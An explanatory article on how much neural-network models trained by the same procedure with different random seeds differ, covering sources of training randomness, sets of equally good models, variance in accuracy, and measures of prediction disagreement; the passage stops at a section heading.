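# Can one trained model stand for all the models its training procedure could have produced?

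## What would it mean for one trained model to represent the others?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a loan application or a photograph, into an output, such as a prediction or a label. The output depends on the model's weights, a large collection of numbers. A training run sets these weights, starting from random values. For each small batch of examples, the computer measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The run stops after thousands or millions of these steps, and the final weights define the trained model.

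Chance enters training at several points. Programmers control most of it with a seed, a number from which the computer generates its random choices, so the choices change only when the seed does. The training procedure is everything besides the seed: the data, the architecture (the layout of the network), the objective that training minimises, and settings such as the size of each weight change. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2024) makes the same division.

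Two models trained by the same procedure with different seeds usually score about the same on a test but give different answers on some of the test cases. Yet people seldom work with more than one. A bank deploys one model, a researcher studies one model, and both tend to describe it as the model the procedure produces. Whether that description is accurate depends partly on how much models from other seeds would differ from it, and partly on what it means for one model to "represent" the others.

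### Why two runs of one procedure differ

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list five sources of randomness in training. Two are the starting weights and the order of the training examples. A third is data augmentation, which randomly crops or mirrors training images to add variety. Some procedures also use dropout or a similar technique, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The least visible source is arithmetic. Software libraries for graphics processors carry out some operations in a way that is faster but does not repeat exactly. In one test, this made a 0.003% difference to a single operation. Setting a random seed does not control this source. A programmer can only turn it off, which reduces speed by roughly 15%.

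In one experiment, even varying only the arithmetic during training made models disagree about as much as varying only the starting weights. Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained it 100 times for each source of chance, varying only that source. The models were about 90% accurate. Two models disagreed on average on 10.7% of the test images when only the starting weights varied, 10.6% when only the order of the data varied, and 10.5% when only the arithmetic varied. When all the sources varied together, they disagreed on 10.7%.

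Training amplifies almost any disturbance. Summers and Dinneen trained one network with every source of chance switched off, then trained it again after changing a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can store, for example from -0.0066514308 to -0.0066514313. The two networks' accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the training data, 2.33 after two, and 10.42 after three. Both ended at about 90% accuracy, but they were different models. When Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment with many such one-bit changes, pairs of models disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, as many as if every starting weight had been new. Runs that were identical for the first 50 of their 500 passes and varied only after that still ended up nearly as far apart.

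This instability did not appear in linear models, which have no hidden layers. A one-bit change left all their test predictions the same, but adding a single hidden layer brought the instability back. On MNIST, an easy task of reading handwritten digits, a one-bit change produced only about half the usual disagreement (0.30% of images against 0.56%). Researchers have also disagreed about which source of variation matters most. Jordan notes two earlier studies in which the starting weights mattered more than the order of the data, one of which used too low a learning rate, and a third that found the reverse.

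The newer evidence from language models mostly fits the view that the sources of randomness are interchangeable. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports runs of a model with 300 million weights. The standard deviation of the final loss (the quantity that training minimises) was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order did, and 0.0082 when both did. These are rough estimates, with five runs for each condition, but they don't single out either source. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), models with 1.3 billion weights still differed substantially on benchmark tests when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights varied. A developer therefore could not remove the differences by fixing just one source. Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable, or nearly so, but it reproduces only one of the possible models and gives no information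 about the others.

### A family of models and a set of equally good ones

Training is random, so each model a procedure could produce has some probability of being the result. The procedure's family is the set of these models with their probabilities. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020) assigns the probabilities to functions, so two networks with different weights count as the same if they give the same outputs. It compares $P(f \mid S)$, the probability that training on data $S$ produces the function $f$, with the probability of getting $f$ by picking weights at random and keeping only those that fit the data. The two probabilities were close, but the differences between them changed with settings such as the batch size. Changing the settings therefore changes the family, even when the data and architecture stay the same.

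Many facts about the models a training procedure produces describe the group as a whole, not any single model. Jordan ran one procedure 60,000 times and found that 36.2% of the resulting models labelled a certain test image correctly. A single model either labels that image correctly or doesn't, so the 36.2% can only be measured across runs.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) use a similar idea in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, but vary the training data instead of the seed. They fitted 100 models to different resamplings of COMPAS, a dataset about which offenders reoffend. All 100 models predicted that one person would reoffend, but they were evenly split on another. If someone picked one of the 100 at random, the choice would determine the second person's prediction but not affect the first's.

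An older way of describing many models at once doesn't use probabilities. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, introduced the name "Rashomon effect" for the fact that many different models often reach about the same minimum error. The name comes from the Japanese film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses to a crime report the same facts but tell very different stories about them. In Breiman's simplest case, a statistician wants to predict something from the best five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five, and usually many of the resulting models have an error within 1% of the lowest but differ in which variables appear to matter.

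Later authors call the collection of such models a Rashomon set. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, define it by starting from a best model $h_0$ and a margin $\epsilon$ and admitting every model of the same type whose error is no more than $\epsilon$ above that of $h_0$. A model $h$ of that type gets in when

$$\text{error}(h) - \text{error}(h_0) \le \epsilon$$

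The error is the share of the training data that a model gets wrong, and the type might be linear classifiers. A plainer name for the collection is "the set of equally good models."

Whether a model belongs to the set depends only on its error, so a model can belong even if no training run would ever find it. A model that training does produce may have too much error to belong. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) therefore point out in *Systemizing Multiplicity* that someone who trains many models has no guarantee that all of them are in the set. Marx and colleagues warn that a sample of models can also miss some of the competing ones, and so make conflicts between equally good models look rarer than they are.

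More important for the question of representation, the set does not rank its members by how likely they are. If an analyst wants an average over it, the weights for that average have to come from somewhere else. Ganesh and colleagues take a probability for each model given the data, discard the models outside the set $R$, and rescale what is left so that it sums to one:

$$\text{Prob}_R(\theta) = \frac{\text{Prob}(\theta \mid D)}{\sum_{\theta' \in R} \text{Prob}(\theta' \mid D)}$$

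A set of equally good models determines which models are included, but the analyst has to supply their probabilities. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) lets the practitioner choose how to measure the size of the set, and the measure may be weighted by a prior (probabilities assumed in advance). "The typical model" of such a set is therefore undefined until someone adds a weighting, and different weightings can pick out different models. In a family, the term has a definite meaning because the training procedure itself makes some models more likely than others.

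### Four classifiers with the same score

Marx and colleagues give a small example with 100 data points. Each point has two features that are either 0 or 1, and each of the four possible combinations has 25 points. Every point is labeled + or −. The models are linear classifiers, each of which divides the plane of the two features with a straight line and predicts + on one side and − on the other.

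| Group (25 points each) | True label | Model a | Model b | Model c | Model d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | − | − | − | − | + |
| (0,1) | + | + | + | − | + |
| (1,0) | + | + | − | + | + |
| (1,1) | − | + | − | − | − |
| Accuracy | | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The four groups sit at the corners of a square, with the two + groups at opposite corners. No straight line can put both + groups on one side and both − groups on the other, so a linear classifier can get at most three groups right. The group it gets wrong can be any of the four. Model a is wrong about (1,1), model b about (1,0), model c about (0,1) and model d about (0,0). More data of the same kind would leave the four models tied.

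A model's outcome pattern is the full list of its decisions, which is its column of the table written out for all 100 points. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) calls this list of predictions, $[f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)]$, a "pattern". Many different lines produce the same pattern as model a, so choosing among them makes no difference to the people or things the data points represent.

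The table shows a set of four equally good models. To treat them as a family, we have to suppose a training procedure that returns each with some probability. If the procedure returns model a for 97 of every 100 seeds and each of the others for one, model a is what it normally produces. If it returns each model for 25 of every 100 seeds, there is no model that it normally produces, even though the table is the same in both cases.

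The example is simplified. Summers and Dinneen found that linear models trained in the usual way do not vary with the seed. The four classifiers tie because Marx and colleagues minimise the error rate itself, and the example uses the seed to choose among them. In a neural network, the variation comes from unstable training, and the models seldom divide the cases so neatly.

### Five senses of "representative"

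A claim about a trained model can be about the artifact, meaning the particular file of weights that somebody tested, or about the procedure that made it. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) draws this distinction for BERT, a Google language model that features in thousands of research papers, most of them based on the same few released files. When such a paper reports that BERT has learned a rule of grammar, the evidence concerns a particular file, but readers may well take the finding to apply to the procedure. To let researchers tell the two apart, Sellam and colleagues trained 25 new BERT models that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data.

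"Representative" is the natural word for a model that can stand for the others its training procedure could have produced, but statisticians have argued about the word since the 1890s. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) lists six uses of "representative sample" that Kruskal and Mosteller found in a 1979 survey: general praise for the data, the absence of selective forces, a miniature of the population, a typical or ideal case, coverage of the population, and a placeholder for a sampling method that the author specifies later. One model can't be a miniature of the population or cover it. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) recounts that the Norwegian statistician Kiaer wanted a sample to be an "approximate miniature" that would show variation and extremes as well as averages, and one model can't show variation.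 If 60% of the models a procedure could produce would approve an applicant, a single model can only approve or refuse, and neither answer reproduces the 60%. A single model could still be representative in five senses.

The weakest sense in which one model can represent the others is equal average performance, meaning that its error rate is about the average for its family. To test this, one trains more models from other seeds and compares their scores, allowing for chance variation from the finite test set. On most tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new models that Sellam and colleagues trained. It beat all 25 on a task that asks whether two questions mean the same thing, and did worse than they did on a reading-comprehension test. The researchers could not reproduce the original recipe exactly, so chance may not fully explain these differences. Still, a model can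 be representative on some tests and not on others.

A much stronger sense requires the same decision on every case. Here the test is to lay outcome patterns side by side, since totals conceal the mismatches. The four classifiers have identical scores, and no two of them have the same pattern. The same gap turns up in real language models. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was generally consistent from seed to seed. They also measured agreement on individual multiple-choice answers with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two models always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. It settled at about 0.5. Someone who wanted to know how well such a model scores could have used nearly any of the ten; someone who wanted to know what it answers to a given question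 could not. (How best to measure disagreement is a matter of its own.)

Whether a model represents the others in this stronger sense seems to depend on its size. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models trained from different seeds assign to the next word. The models' predictions first became more similar, then diverged sharply. Later in training, the larger models slowly became more similar again, but the smaller ones never did. The models also agreed more on frequent words and function words such as "the" than on rare words and content words. A model may therefore represent the others in some kinds of cases long before it does so in all of them.

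A model can also represent its family by being central or by being the most common member. The central model is the one whose outcome pattern is on average closest to those of the others, and the most common model has the pattern the procedure produces most often. Both depend on how likely the procedure is to produce each pattern, so identifying either requires training many models and comparing their patterns or counting how often each occurs. Either kind of model can disagree with the others on some cases. Chasalow and Levy repeat a textbook example of estimating the average length of people's right arms by picking those whose left arms are closest to the average. This works because people's left and right arms match so closely in length. Similarly, a model that is central on one test set is central in other respects only to the extent that behaviour in those respects correlates with behaviour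 on the test, an assumption that needs checking.

Being a fair random draw is a different kind of property because it depends on how the model was chosen, which the weights don't reveal. Checking it requires a record that the developer fixed the seed before seeing any results and kept the resulting model. Jordan describes a strategy that fails this test: researchers repeat the last stage of training many times and keep the best-scoring run. Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, traces the distinction between a fair procedure and a sample whose composition matches the population back to Kiaer, who wanted both but did not always get both. A fair procedure can produce a lopsided sample, just as ten tosses of a fair coin need not give five heads. The statistician Jerzy Neyman resolved the matter in 1934 by applying "representative" to the sampling method instead of the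 sample. But a method that is right in the long run is little help to someone who gets a lopsided sample, whom another statistician, Stephan, called "the victim of a poor draw" in 1939.

A model drawn at random can be a poor example of what its training procedure usually produces. Van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers among their 50 runs, both at the largest model size. Each had accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for that size on at least one task, and in both runs the loss had jumped suddenly during training. Their seeds had been chosen in the same way as the others, so both models were still fair draws. Conversely, if someone trains a hundred models and keeps the most central one, that model is typical but not randomly drawn.

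Researchers usually need the last sense, in which the model justifies a conclusion about its training procedure. Whether it does always depends on the conclusion. The direct test is to repeat the study on models trained from other seeds and see whether the finding holds. Sellam and colleagues' method, the Multi-Bootstrap, summarises a procedure by its average result over seeds, with a margin of uncertainty.

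Equal performance cannot replace that test, because models that perform equally well can still differ in how they relate the inputs to the output. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, with new starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions. Their test errors were about equal, but each implied a different relationship between the inputs and the output. Training the network once would have given a sound estimate of its error but no sound basis for concluding how the inputs were related to the output. Agreement on decisions cannot replace the test either. Marx and colleagues draw two classifiers that make the same prediction on every training point but imply different things about which of two variables matters more.

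A single run is enough to show that a training procedure can produce a result, even if that run is atypical. For example, either of the two outlier runs in *PolyPythias* establishes that the procedure sometimes produces a sudden jump in the loss, but one run cannot show how often this happens.

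## Are models from the same procedure equally good on average?

Anyone who cares only about the number of mistakes has good reason to think that one model can represent the rest. A company that sorts a million photographs by machine, for example, may care little which photographs are sorted wrongly, as long as few are. One model is enough for this company if all the models have nearly the same error rate. Test scores vary from seed to seed by amounts that researchers take seriously, but in the best-studied example, nearly all of this variation comes from the particular collection of test cases and very little from differences in the models' quality.

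### Do lucky seeds stay lucky?

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds, at about 30 seconds each. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Many researchers would have accepted a gap that large as a real improvement if it had come from a new method. Training longer, with 500 seeds, barely reduced the standard deviation, to 0.20 points. Picard concluded that some seeds are "intrinsically better than others". On this view, many published gains may be partly due to lucky seeds that researchers found unintentionally while trying one small change after another.

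The worry about published gains is reasonable, but the conclusion about seeds doesn't follow. If 10,000 scores come from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, the best and worst should be about 1.8 points apart, and they were. A spread that persists after longer training also doesn't show that the high-scoring seeds would do well on other photographs. Checking this requires testing the same models on two separate sets of images.

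Jordan did this in work first posted in 2023 and published in 2024. The models were again nine-layer classifiers for CIFAR-10. Jordan trained them for four different lengths, with 60,000 runs of each. (Length is a setting, so strictly these are four training procedures with four families.)

| Passes through the training data | Standard deviation of test accuracy (points) | Gap between best and worst run (points) |
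|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 1.87 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 1.4 |

After 64 passes the average accuracy was 94.42%, and some seeds produced models above 95%, with at least 10% fewer errors than average. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into odd-numbered and even-numbered halves and scored every model on both. After short training, models that did well on one half tended to do well on the other. After 64 passes this relationship had almost disappeared. Of the 60,000 models, the one that scored best on the first half did no better than average on the second. The top quarter of models on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points. A developer who kept retraining until the test score looked good would have gained almost no accuracy on new images.

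### Splitting the variation in two

The error rate that matters to a user is the true error, the rate over the whole population of cases. A test set can only estimate it, because the set is a finite sample from that population. Jordan shows how to estimate the variation in true error between models trained with different seeds.

Let $e_i(h)$ be 1 if model $h$ gets case $i$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The model's error on a test set $S$ of $n$ cases is the average of these numbers. The variance of an average is the sum of the variances of its terms and the covariances of all pairs of terms, divided by $n^2$:

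$$\text{Var}_h(\text{err}_S(h)) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i} \text{Var}_h(e_i(h)) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i \ne j} \text{Cov}_h(e_i(h), e_j(h))$$

The subscript $h$ means that the models vary while the test set stays the same. In the first sum, each case $i$ contributes $\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of models that get it wrong. This term is zero when all the models are right or all are wrong, and largest when they are evenly split.

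The second sum concerns pairs of cases. A covariance is positive when the models that get one case wrong tend to get the other wrong too. If some models are better than others overall, the covariances will be positive on average, since a better model is more likely to be right about both cases. The average covariance, over pairs of cases drawn at random from the population, exactly equals the variance of the true error. This is because the true error is an average over cases, so squaring a model's deviation from the family's mean error gives an average over pairs of cases.

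The first sum has $n$ terms and the second has $n(n-1)$. Averaging over all the test sets of size $n$ that one might have drawn gives

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[\text{Var}_h(\text{err}_S(h))\big] = \frac{1}{n}\,V + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Big)\text{Var}_h(\text{err}(h))$$

where $V$ is the average variance on a single case and $\text{err}(h)$ is the true error. The first part shrinks as the test set grows. The second part, the real difference in quality, hardly depends on the size of the test set.

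The four linear classifiers from the previous section show how the first part can account for all of the variance. Suppose the procedure returns each classifier for a quarter of its seeds, and the four groups of points make up equal shares of the population. Each model misclassifies exactly one group, so each has a true error of 25% and the true variance is zero. Now draw 100 test points at random. The groups will seldom have exactly 25 points each, and if the sample contains 31 points from (1,1), model a will have a test error of 31%. One model in four misclassifies each point, so $V = \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{3}{4} = 0.1875$. Dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points between the test errors of four equally good models.

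### Independent errors

The second sum is zero if we assume that the procedure makes independent errors, meaning that the covariance is zero for every pair of test cases. Knowing that a model got one image wrong then doesn't help predict whether it got another wrong. Training a model is like tossing a set of coins once, with one coin for each image and a different bias for each coin.

The fully trained classifiers are nearly equally good on average. Of these models, 36.2% correctly labelled the test image from the previous section, and 60.7% correctly labelled another. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of the models would have labelled both correctly, and 21.83% did. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by more than two percentage points, and the images in those pairs looked alike.

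Independent errors would give the 64-pass models a standard deviation of 0.145 points on the test set, and Jordan observed 0.149. The small excess is what allows an estimate of the true variance:

$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\text{Var}_h(\text{err}_S(h)) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right)$$

This gives a standard deviation of about 0.033 points for the true error. The variance in true error between models is about a twentieth of the variance measured on the test set. On a million new photographs, the average model would make about 55,800 mistakes, and the count for a single model would typically differ from that by about 330.

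Jordan found much the same on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Across 1,000 runs of an 18-layer network, accuracy on the usual test images had a standard deviation of 0.118 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation of the true error was only 0.034 points.

The errors of the four classifiers are strongly dependent. A model that is wrong about one point in a group is wrong about the whole group and right about the other three groups. The positive covariances within groups and the negative ones between groups cancel, so the models all have the same true error. Equal true error therefore doesn't require independent errors, and models that have it can fail on entirely different kinds of case.

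### Predicting the variation from one run

Jordan's estimate needs many runs. For tasks with two possible answers, a shortcut needs only one. It depends on class-wise calibration, a property that Jiang and colleagues found in neural networks in 2021. Take all the images that 30% to 40% of a family's models label "cat". If the family is class-wise calibrated, 30% to 40% of those images really are cats. More generally, for every answer $c$ and every share $q$,

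$$P\big(y = c \mid \text{a share } q \text{ of the models answers } c\big) = q$$

With two answers, yes and no, calibration ties the variation between models to their error rate. Consider the cases on which a share $q$ of the models answers yes. Whichever answer is right, the variance on each case is $q(1-q)$. Calibration implies that the right answer is yes for a share $q$ of these cases. The models that answer yes are therefore wrong on a share $1-q$ of the cases, and those that answer no are wrong on a share $q$. The average error is $q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$, which is exactly twice the variance. Since this holds for every $q$, the average variance on a single case is half the average error. Putting that into the split above, and dropping the true variance because it is small, gives

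$$\text{Var}_h(\text{err}_S(h)) \approx \frac{\text{err}}{2n}$$

If a procedure's models average 10% error on a test set of 1,000 cases, the variance of their error rates is $0.10 / 2{,}000 = 0.00005$, and the standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points. The difference between two such models has a standard deviation of about one percentage point. A developer who trains twice and gets accuracies of 89.5% and 90.5% therefore has no reason to think the second model is better.

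To test the formula, Jordan divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in 511 different ways and trained models to tell the groups apart. The formula accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the standard deviation from task to task. The textbook formula for the variance, $\text{err}(1-\text{err})/n$, did far worse. In the example, it gives a standard deviation of about 0.95 points, which is too high because it treats all cases as equally hard. With more than two classes, calibration gives only a lower limit on the variance, $\text{err}/(nk)$ for $k$ classes. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, that is a standard deviation of about 0.07 points, half of what Jordan observed.

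Calibration makes some variation in test scores unavoidable as long as models make errors, but it does not limit variation in the true error. It is also a pattern that has been observed but not fully explained, and a family of models can lack it, as the four classifiers do. Three of them predict + for the group (0,1), so if the four were calibrated, 75% of that group would be +, but all of it is. The formula would give a standard deviation of 3.5 points on 100 random test points, compared with the 4.3 worked out above.

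### Where some models really are better

The first exception Jordan found was short training. After 4 passes, the estimated standard deviation of the true error was 0.52 points, nearly all of the 0.56 seen on the test set, so a lucky seed at this stage does give a better model. Training settings also matter. Doubling the learning rate (the size of each weight change) from its best value raised the standard deviation on the test set only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated true variance grew fivefold. Leaving out data augmentation and discarding 80% of the training images each lowered accuracy to about 87.5%, but the models trained without augmentation varied more than three times as much.

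A second exception is unstable fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means taking a model already trained on a large body of data and training it further on a small set of examples for a particular task. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The standard deviation of the test-set error was 0.80 points for the smaller model, BERT-base, and 2.24 for BERT-large. The estimated standard deviation of the true error was 0.21 for BERT-base and 2.08 for BERT-large. Most of the variation in BERT-base therefore came from the test set, while nearly all the variation in BERT-large came from real differences between the trained models.

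The third exception arises when models are tested on a different kind of data from what they were trained on. Jordan tested the 1,000 ImageNet models on several other image collections. On ImageNet-V2, a newer collection meant to resemble the original, the true standard deviation was still small, at 0.071 points. It rose to 0.181 on artistic renderings of the same classes, 0.179 on ObjectNet, which also differs from the training data, and 0.257 on sketches. The variance on sketches was 58 times that on ordinary photographs. Among 50 such models, at least one pair would probably differ in accuracy on sketches by more than a point.

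A seed that gave high accuracy on one kind of unfamiliar image did not generally do so on another. Accuracy on sketches was weakly related to accuracy on the renderings, many of which look like sketches, and had no detectable relation to accuracy on ObjectNet. The models are equally good at the task they were trained for but differ in which unfamiliar images they classify well, so they should not be ranked as better or worse overall.

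### When one score is unreliable

These results come from image classifiers and small language models from 2023–24. Later work has mostly used only a few seeds, too few for Jordan's estimate, but it broadly fits the same pattern. Models vary little after long training on plenty of data, but sometimes vary a lot when trained on little data.

Three pretraining runs in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) had average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, although their scores on a grammar test varied by 1.6 points. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports three runs of each of several procedures that train language models to write code by trial and error. The standard deviation across runs was at most about half a point for models with 32 billion weights and 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), three near-identical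 training runs of a software agent differed by about 1.6 points on one group of benchmarks and 2.0 on another. Retesting one of these models changed most of its scores by 0.3 to 3.7 points, so much of the apparent difference between runs came from the testing.

With little training data, a single run's score can be a very poor guide to the average score. In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict quantities such as the demand for rental bicycles in Seoul. The networks output a range of likely values with their probabilities, and the score measured how well that forecast matched what happened. The training was repeated 50 times at each of nine training sizes, from 10 to 2,000 examples. For one common method, in which the network learns to predict its own margin of error, the scores varied most at certain intermediate sizes. With 100 examples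 of the Seoul data, a single run had a 5.9% chance of scoring within 10% of the average. On a robot-arm dataset, the worst size was 500 examples, where the chance was 14%.

The peak on the robot-arm data stayed at 500 examples whether Zhan and colleagues used 20, 30 or 50 repetitions, so it was not due to chance in the sample. A different training objective removed most of the irregularity. These figures overstate the effect of the seed alone, because every repetition also drew a new training set. The peaks didn't appear in classification tasks, the kind that Jordan studied.

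Fine-tuning remains a common source of real differences, even in models much larger than BERT. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model with about 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. Three seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Test-set luck probably doesn't explain the second seed's low score, because that model's logic score fell by about 20 points and it left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, against 10% and 3% for the others. The 7.7-point gap was larger than every effect of data or method they had been trying to interpret. However, three runs are too few to show how often such a drop happens.

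In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) fine-tuned nine language models to detect invented answers, using four training-data sizes and 59 runs for each of the 36 combinations. With RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, and 2,000 training examples, most runs scored about 0.97 (0.5 is chance), but 12 of the 59 fell below 0.70. Almost no run scored near the average of 0.884. The random seed also determined which examples were drawn from a larger pool, so here too some of the variation comes from the data. But the paper cites earlier experiments in which runs failed even with the training set held fixed.

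A developer who has trained once cannot tell a reliable procedure from one like this. Even five good runs are weak evidence, because a procedure that fails in 37% of runs will still succeed five times in a row about one time in ten ($0.63^5 \approx 0.1$). A good record on one dataset also doesn't guarantee success on another. BERT-base succeeded in all 59 runs on one version of the task with 500 examples, but failed in 20 of 29 runs when Choi and colleagues applied the same training settings to dialogues. Developers seldom publish results from more than one run. Choi and colleagues found such results for only three of the 300 fine-tuned language models whose public descriptions they examined.

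A small test set cannot explain every case where scores vary between seeds. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapts a vision model to new object-detection tasks from a few examples. Over three seeds, the standard deviation averaged 28% of the mean score. Scores varied least on the dataset with only 34 test images, and a dataset with 500 was among the most variable. If small test sets caused the variation, the dataset with fewer test images should have varied more.

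Models with similar accuracy can still differ on average in other respects. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures the share of inputs for which one can prove that no small change would alter the model's answer. Across ten seeds, this share had a standard deviation of 28.8 points and a range of 83. Seeds that did well on one set of test data often did well on another, with a correlation of 96.3% in one case and 45.5% in another, compared with 3.1% for accuracy in Jordan's experiment. Image generators also differ on average, but less. In *The FID Lottery* (2026), retraining moved a standard score of image quality 3.2 times as much as generating new images from the same model, although the standard deviation between the 25 seeds was only about 1.3% of the score.

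One model can therefore represent its family in the weakest of the five senses, equal average performance, if training is long and stable and the new cases resemble the training data. The company with a million photographs can then train once and use the result, and its uncertainty about the error rate will come mainly from the size of its test set. If it fine-tuned on a few hundred examples instead, it would need several runs to know whether one was enough. Models with equal average performance can still give different answers for the person in a particular photograph. When Jordan trained pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers for 128 passes with different seeds, they gave different answers on 5.19% of the test images.

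## How often do equally good models disagree about the same case?

An error rate measures how often a model is wrong but doesn't show which cases it gets wrong. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) compares a model that is 90% accurate with one that is 91% accurate. The two disagree on 1% of cases if the second corrects some of the first one's mistakes and makes no new ones, but on 19% if they never get the same case wrong. A bank that replaced the first model with the second could therefore give a different answer to almost one applicant in five while its accuracy rose by one percentage point.

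Two image classifiers that differ only in their random seed often disagree on about as many cases as each gets wrong. In a large group of such models, the share of cases on which at least one gives a different answer from the others can be several times higher.

### Four measures of disagreement

The disagreement rate of two models $h$ and $h'$ is the share of the $n$ cases on which their decisions differ:

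$$\text{Dis}(h, h') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \ne h'(x_i)]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the two decisions differ and 0 when they match. For a family of models, the natural measure is the expected disagreement rate, the average disagreement between two models drawn independently according to their probability of being produced.

Self-consistency applies the same idea to a single case. Cooper and colleagues define it as the probability that two independently drawn models agree on that case. If a share $q$ of the models answers yes and the rest answer no,

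$$\text{SC}(x) = q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 1 - 2q(1-q)$$

The probability that two randomly drawn models agree on a case is 1 when the models are unanimous and 0.5 when they are evenly split. Averaged over all cases, it equals one minus the expected disagreement rate. Cooper and colleagues estimate it for each case as $1 - 2B_0B_1/(B(B-1))$, where $B$ is the number of trained models, $B_1$ of which predict yes and $B_0$ no. The estimate is 0.495 for the person on whom their 100 COMPAS models split evenly.

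The other two measures, from Marx and colleagues, concern a set of equally good models $S$ and a baseline model $h_0$, the one that somebody would otherwise deploy. Ambiguity is the share of cases that at least one model in the set would decide differently from the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share that any single model in the set would change:

$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \max_{h \in S} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)]$$

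$$\text{discrepancy} = \max_{h \in S} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)]$$

Ambiguity is always at least as large as discrepancy, because the changed predictions it counts can come from different models, while those counted in discrepancy must all come from one model.

The four linear classifiers from the first section show how much these figures can differ. Any two of them disagree on two groups, or 50 of the 100 points, so the discrepancy is 50%. For every point, at least one classifier disagrees with model a, so the ambiguity is 100% when model a is the baseline. If the procedure returns each classifier for a quarter of its seeds, two independent draws give different classifiers three quarters of the time, so the expected disagreement is $\frac{3}{4} \times 50\% = 37.5\%$. The table also shows the procedure that returns model a for 97 of every 100 seeds.

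| Measure | Each model 25% of seeds | Model a 97%, others 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| Expected disagreement | 37.5% | 2.9% |
| Average self-consistency | 0.625 | 0.971 |
| Ambiguity | 100% | 100% |
| Discrepancy | 50% | 50% |

Ambiguity and discrepancy are the same for both procedures because a set of equally good models doesn't include how likely each model is to be produced. These two measures describe what could happen to a case if someone could pick any model in the set, while expected disagreement and self-consistency describe what is likely to happen if someone trains again.

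A developer who trains several models can also count the cases on which at least two of them disagree, but this count depends heavily on the number of models. If each of the four classifiers is equally likely to be drawn, two draws disagree on 37.5% of points on average, while ten draws include a disagreement on 94% ($1 - 0.75^{10} - 0.25^{10}$).

### How accuracy limits disagreement

When two models give different yes-or-no answers, exactly one of them is wrong. The cases on which they disagree are therefore the ones that only one of them gets wrong. Adding the two error rates counts each shared mistake twice, so

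$$\text{Dis}(h, h') = \text{err}(h) + \text{err}(h') - 2\,\text{err}(h \text{ and } h')$$

where the last term is the share of cases that both models get wrong. This share can't be negative, so the disagreement rate is at most the sum of the two error rates. A model in the set of equally good models has an error of at most $\text{err}(h_0) + \epsilon$. This gives the bound that Marx and colleagues prove:

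$$\text{discrepancy} \le 2\,\text{err}(h_0) + \epsilon$$

For the four classifiers, the bound is $2 \times 25\% + 0 = 50\%$, and they reach it because no two of them are wrong about the same point. The bound doesn't apply to ambiguity, which is 100% in this example.

Any single competitor can therefore disagree with a very accurate model on only a small fraction of cases. At a given error rate, how often two models disagree depends on how many mistakes they share.

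### Why disagreement often equals error

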